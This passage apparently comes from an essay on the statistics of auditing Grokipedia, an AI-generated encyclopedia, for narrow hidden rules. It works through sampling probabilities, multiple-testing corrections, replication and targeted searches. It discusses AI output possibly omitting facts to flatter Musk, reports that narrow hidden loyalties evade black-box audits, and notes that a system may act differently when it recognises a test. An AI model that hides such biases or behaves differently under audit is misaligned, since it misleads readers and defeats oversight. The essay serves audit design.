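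An average over many articles can hide a shift in a few of them. Koch and Posztos found that Republican biographies shifted right by 0.126, but the average shift across all 98,013 biographies they could match was only 0.002. If only the 572 Republican biographies had shifted, the average would have been 0.0007. A rule that shifted one senator's biography by 0.126 would change the average by about 0.000001.

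### The chance of missing every affected article

Suppose that a rule affects *m* of an encyclopedia's *N* articles, and that an auditor reads *n* articles picked at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − *m*/*N* of being unaffected, so the chance that the auditor misses every affected article is

(1 − m/N)ⁿ

Grokipedia has about six million articles. If a rule affects 600 of them, a random sample of 17,790 misses them all about 17% of the time:

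(1 − 600/6,000,000)¹⁷⁷⁹⁰ = 0.9999¹⁷⁷⁹⁰ ≈ 0.17

For a 95% chance of including even one, the auditor needs about 30,000 articles.

Mohammadi and Yasseri's sample of 17,790 articles came from Wikipedia's most-edited pages, so it would be more likely than a random sample to include articles affected by a rule about celebrities, and less likely to include ones affected by a rule about provincial judges. They measured lean through the news outlets cited, so they would detect a missing paragraph only if losing its citations changed the average.

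Comparing matched pairs of articles can't detect a rule that bars an article entirely. *Epistemic Substitution* examined 1,048 titles and left out 20 because Grokipedia had no page for them. Mohammadi and Yasseri found no match for 2,210 of their 20,000 pages. Most of these gaps probably have ordinary causes, such as the two sites writing a title differently, but an auditor looking for a narrow rule should read the list of missing titles before discarding it.

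The same arithmetic limits what a clean sample can prove. If an event never occurs in *n* cases, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most 3/*n*, which *Missing data as data* calls the rule of three. After 17,790 randomly chosen articles with no sign of a rule, the limit is 0.017%, or about 1,000 articles on a site of six million. That would be strong evidence against a rule affecting one article in a hundred, but a rule about one billionaire's companies could easily affect fewer articles than the limit. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the same formula and tells them to ask first how thoroughly anyone looked for the side effect.

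An auditor who guesses correctly where to look can sample far fewer articles. Suppose the auditor suspects a category of 6,000 articles, perhaps those on Musk's companies, colleagues and competitors, and the category does contain all 600 affected articles. One in ten articles in the category is then affected, so a random sample of 29 is enough for a 95% chance of including at least one affected article (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.953).

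The difference matters most when a person has to read the articles. In Mohammadi and Yasseri's divergent pairs, Wikipedia's article averages 6,915 words and Grokipedia's 8,983. At 250 words a minute, reading both versions takes about 31 hours for 29 such articles and about 16 years of full-time work for 30,000.

The benefit depends on the quality of the guess:

| Affected articles in the guessed category of 6,000 | Articles needed for a 95% chance of including one |
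|---|---|
| 600 | 29 |
| 300 | 59 |
| 60 | about 300 |
| none | no number is enough |

### Recognising an affected article

Software can avoid the sampling problem by comparing every article. *What did Elon change?* compared nearly all the articles in the first version of the site. A full comparison includes every article the rule affected, but the auditor still has to recognise which ones they are.

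A rule about lawsuits might remove one paragraph from a company's entry. If Grok has rewritten the whole entry, it may also have cut dozens of other details for length or sourcing, which makes the missing lawsuit hard to pick out. Only someone who knows about the lawsuit and expects to see it would recognise that the omission matters.

Articles that Grok adapted from Wikipedia are easier to check. *What did Elon change?* notes that these articles carried a public log of Grok's edits to the Wikipedia text, so a deleted paragraph should be visible there. Articles without Wikipedia's licence, including most of those on controversial subjects, had no log.

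The formula can allow for an auditor who misses the problem in some affected articles. If the auditor notices it in only one in ten, the effective number of affected articles falls from 600 to 60. The random sample then has to grow from 30,000 to about 300,000, and the sample from the well-guessed category from 29 to about 300.

A single omission looks like an ordinary lapse even when an auditor recognises it, so the auditor would want to find several similar ones before suspecting a rule. To have a 95% chance of finding at least five of the 600 affected articles, the auditor would need to check a random sample of about 92,000 articles, assuming they recognise every affected article in it.

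### Too many suspects

An auditor who doesn't suspect any particular topic could test them all. Kröger and Barkett designed their audit to run topic by topic, partly because people can't inspect a wide range of topics by hand. For Grokipedia, an auditor might sort the articles into 1,000 topics, such as individual companies, wars and political families, and test whether each topic's articles have shifted unusually far from Wikipedia's.

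If no rule exists, 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold will still give about 50 false alarms. Each would have a name, a *p*-value and some odd-looking passages attached, and a determined critic could make up a motive for most of them.

Counting the alarms doesn't help much. With 1,000 independent tests and no rules, the auditor would expect about 50 alarms, and the number would typically vary by about seven in either direction. If ten topics had rules and the tests caught eight of them, the auditor would expect about 58 alarms, which could easily happen by chance without any rules.

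The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a topic would need a *p*-value below 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. This removes nearly all the false alarms, but also most of the correct detections. If a test's errors follow a bell curve, an 80% chance of detecting a rule at the 0.05 threshold falls to about 10% at 0.00005. The auditor could restore the 80% chance by testing about three times as many articles per topic, but if a rule concerns one small company, Grokipedia may not have that many articles about it.

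Jafari and Ansari-Pour (2018), in *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?*, prefer a less strict correction, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false. In their example of ten genes, four are significant without correction, three under this method and two under Bonferroni. The method ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. The smallest is still multiplied by the full number of tests, as under Bonferroni, so the method helps when many topics have rules but hardly at all when only one does.

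Schmidt (2025), in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, argues that corrections don't separate true results from false ones, and that replication is more useful for this. An auditor would replicate the results by testing the flagged topics again on a fresh sample. In the following invented example, ten of 1,000 topics have a rule, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a rule at the 0.05 threshold.

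| Method | Rules found, out of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, threshold 0.05 | 8 | about 50 |
| One sample, threshold 0.00005 | 1 | almost none |
| Two samples, threshold 0.05 each time | 6 | 2 or 3 |

The auditor needs the second sample only for the 58 or so flagged topics, and can halve the remaining false alarms by requiring both results to point in the same direction.

The second sample has to use new articles, because downloading the same ones again would reproduce any chance pattern in them. If the suspected rule is about a person, the auditor can look at other articles where that person comes up. A rule against mentioning an executive's fraud conviction should affect the articles on the company and the trial as well as the executive's biography. If only the biography omits the conviction, a rule is less likely.

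Replication protects against chance but not against every mistake. DiResta and Robertson suspected that Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, when the real cause was a site-wide halt. A second sample of sensitive topics would still have supported their suspicion, because the halt affected every topic.

### Owners, allies and rivals

The strongest objection to these calculations is that auditors can choose which articles to check. A company is most likely to write a narrow rule about its owner or the owner's friends or enemies, and Musk's are well known.

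Researchers can find very rare things if they know what to look for. *What did Elon change?* found that Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, according to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation. Even if each citation was in a different article, a random sample of 17,790 articles from the launch version would have had about a 43% chance of missing them all. The researchers found them because they already had a list of disreputable websites to check for.

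The best-known example of a targeted search for an omission involves Musk's own entry. DW's *How unbiased is Elon Musk's Grokipedia really?* (2025), published two days after the launch, reported that the entry didn't mention the hand gesture Musk had made in January, which many people regarded as a Nazi salute. Wikipedia's entry on Musk was much shorter, so lack of space can't explain the omission. The gesture was an obvious thing to check, since Wikipedia's sentence about it was apparently Musk's breaking point with the site, according to Prospect. Reporters went straight to Musk's entry, whereas a random sample of thirty of the 885,000 articles would have had about a 1 in 30,000 chance of including it.

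The Intercept (2025) found that Grokipedia's entry on the AfD, the German far-right party that Musk praised before the 2025 election, had a whole section called "Media Portrayals and Alleged Bias", and said the section parroted the party's complaints. Michigan Public reported that the entry on Wikipedia, Grokipedia's rival, accused that site of "ideological skew" to the left. Both passages allege bias in established sources, so a broad instruction to distrust the mainstream press would explain them at least as well as narrow rules about the AfD and Wikipedia. The omission of the gesture is harder to explain that way, because a model following that broad instruction could have reported the event and disputed the interpretation.

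Even so, the omission doesn't prove there is a rule about Musk, because Grok might also leave out comparable episodes from the lives of people he has never met.

### What chosen examples can't show

Journalists pick the entries where they expect to find problems, and they rarely report on entries that have none. Suppose one in five Grokipedia biographies leaves out a major controversy, regardless of the subject. Reporters who read only the entries on Musk and his friends would find only omissions that flatter that group, and the result would look like favouritism.

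A rule is also harder to find when it affects articles that few people read. By August 2026 Musk's entry had received 16 million views, according to DiResta and Robertson, while millions of minor pages had received none. Readers will probably notice an odd omission in Musk's entry, but they might never notice the same omission in the biography of a Portuguese shipping magnate.

The examples also can't show how common a rule's effects are. Reporters who checked Musk's entry would find the gesture missing whether the rule protected 600 people or only Musk. DW wrote that it was too early to assess Grokipedia's accuracy on a large scale.

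In a fairer version of the journalists' search, the auditor would list 50 well-documented controversies about Musk and his allies before opening Grokipedia, along with 50 of similar size and age about people with no known connection to him. Somebody else would then check which ones the entries mention. If the entries omitted 30 of the first group and 12 of the second (invented figures), chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand attempts. That would be good evidence of special treatment, though not of an instruction. Koch and Posztos's comparison of races with and without money from Musk's PAC also had a control group, and it found no sign of favouritism.

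The gap would apply only to the people on the list. To estimate how many articles across the site leave out a major controversy, the auditor would have to go back to a random sample and read it closely.

A list also depends on the auditor's guess about whom the company favours. A company might want to protect an investor whose stake isn't public, or a customer it is still negotiating with. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box audits were weak against narrow hidden loyalties when the auditors didn't know whom the model favoured. A system may also treat requests differently if it recognises them as tests.

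The people described in the articles can sometimes supply the missing evidence. Adair and Sanger found mistakes in their own entries that a stranger would probably have missed, and a critic singled out by a rule would be well placed to notice. An investor whose scandal had disappeared from the encyclopedia would have no reason to complain, so these people are much more likely to expose rules that harm them than rules that protect them.
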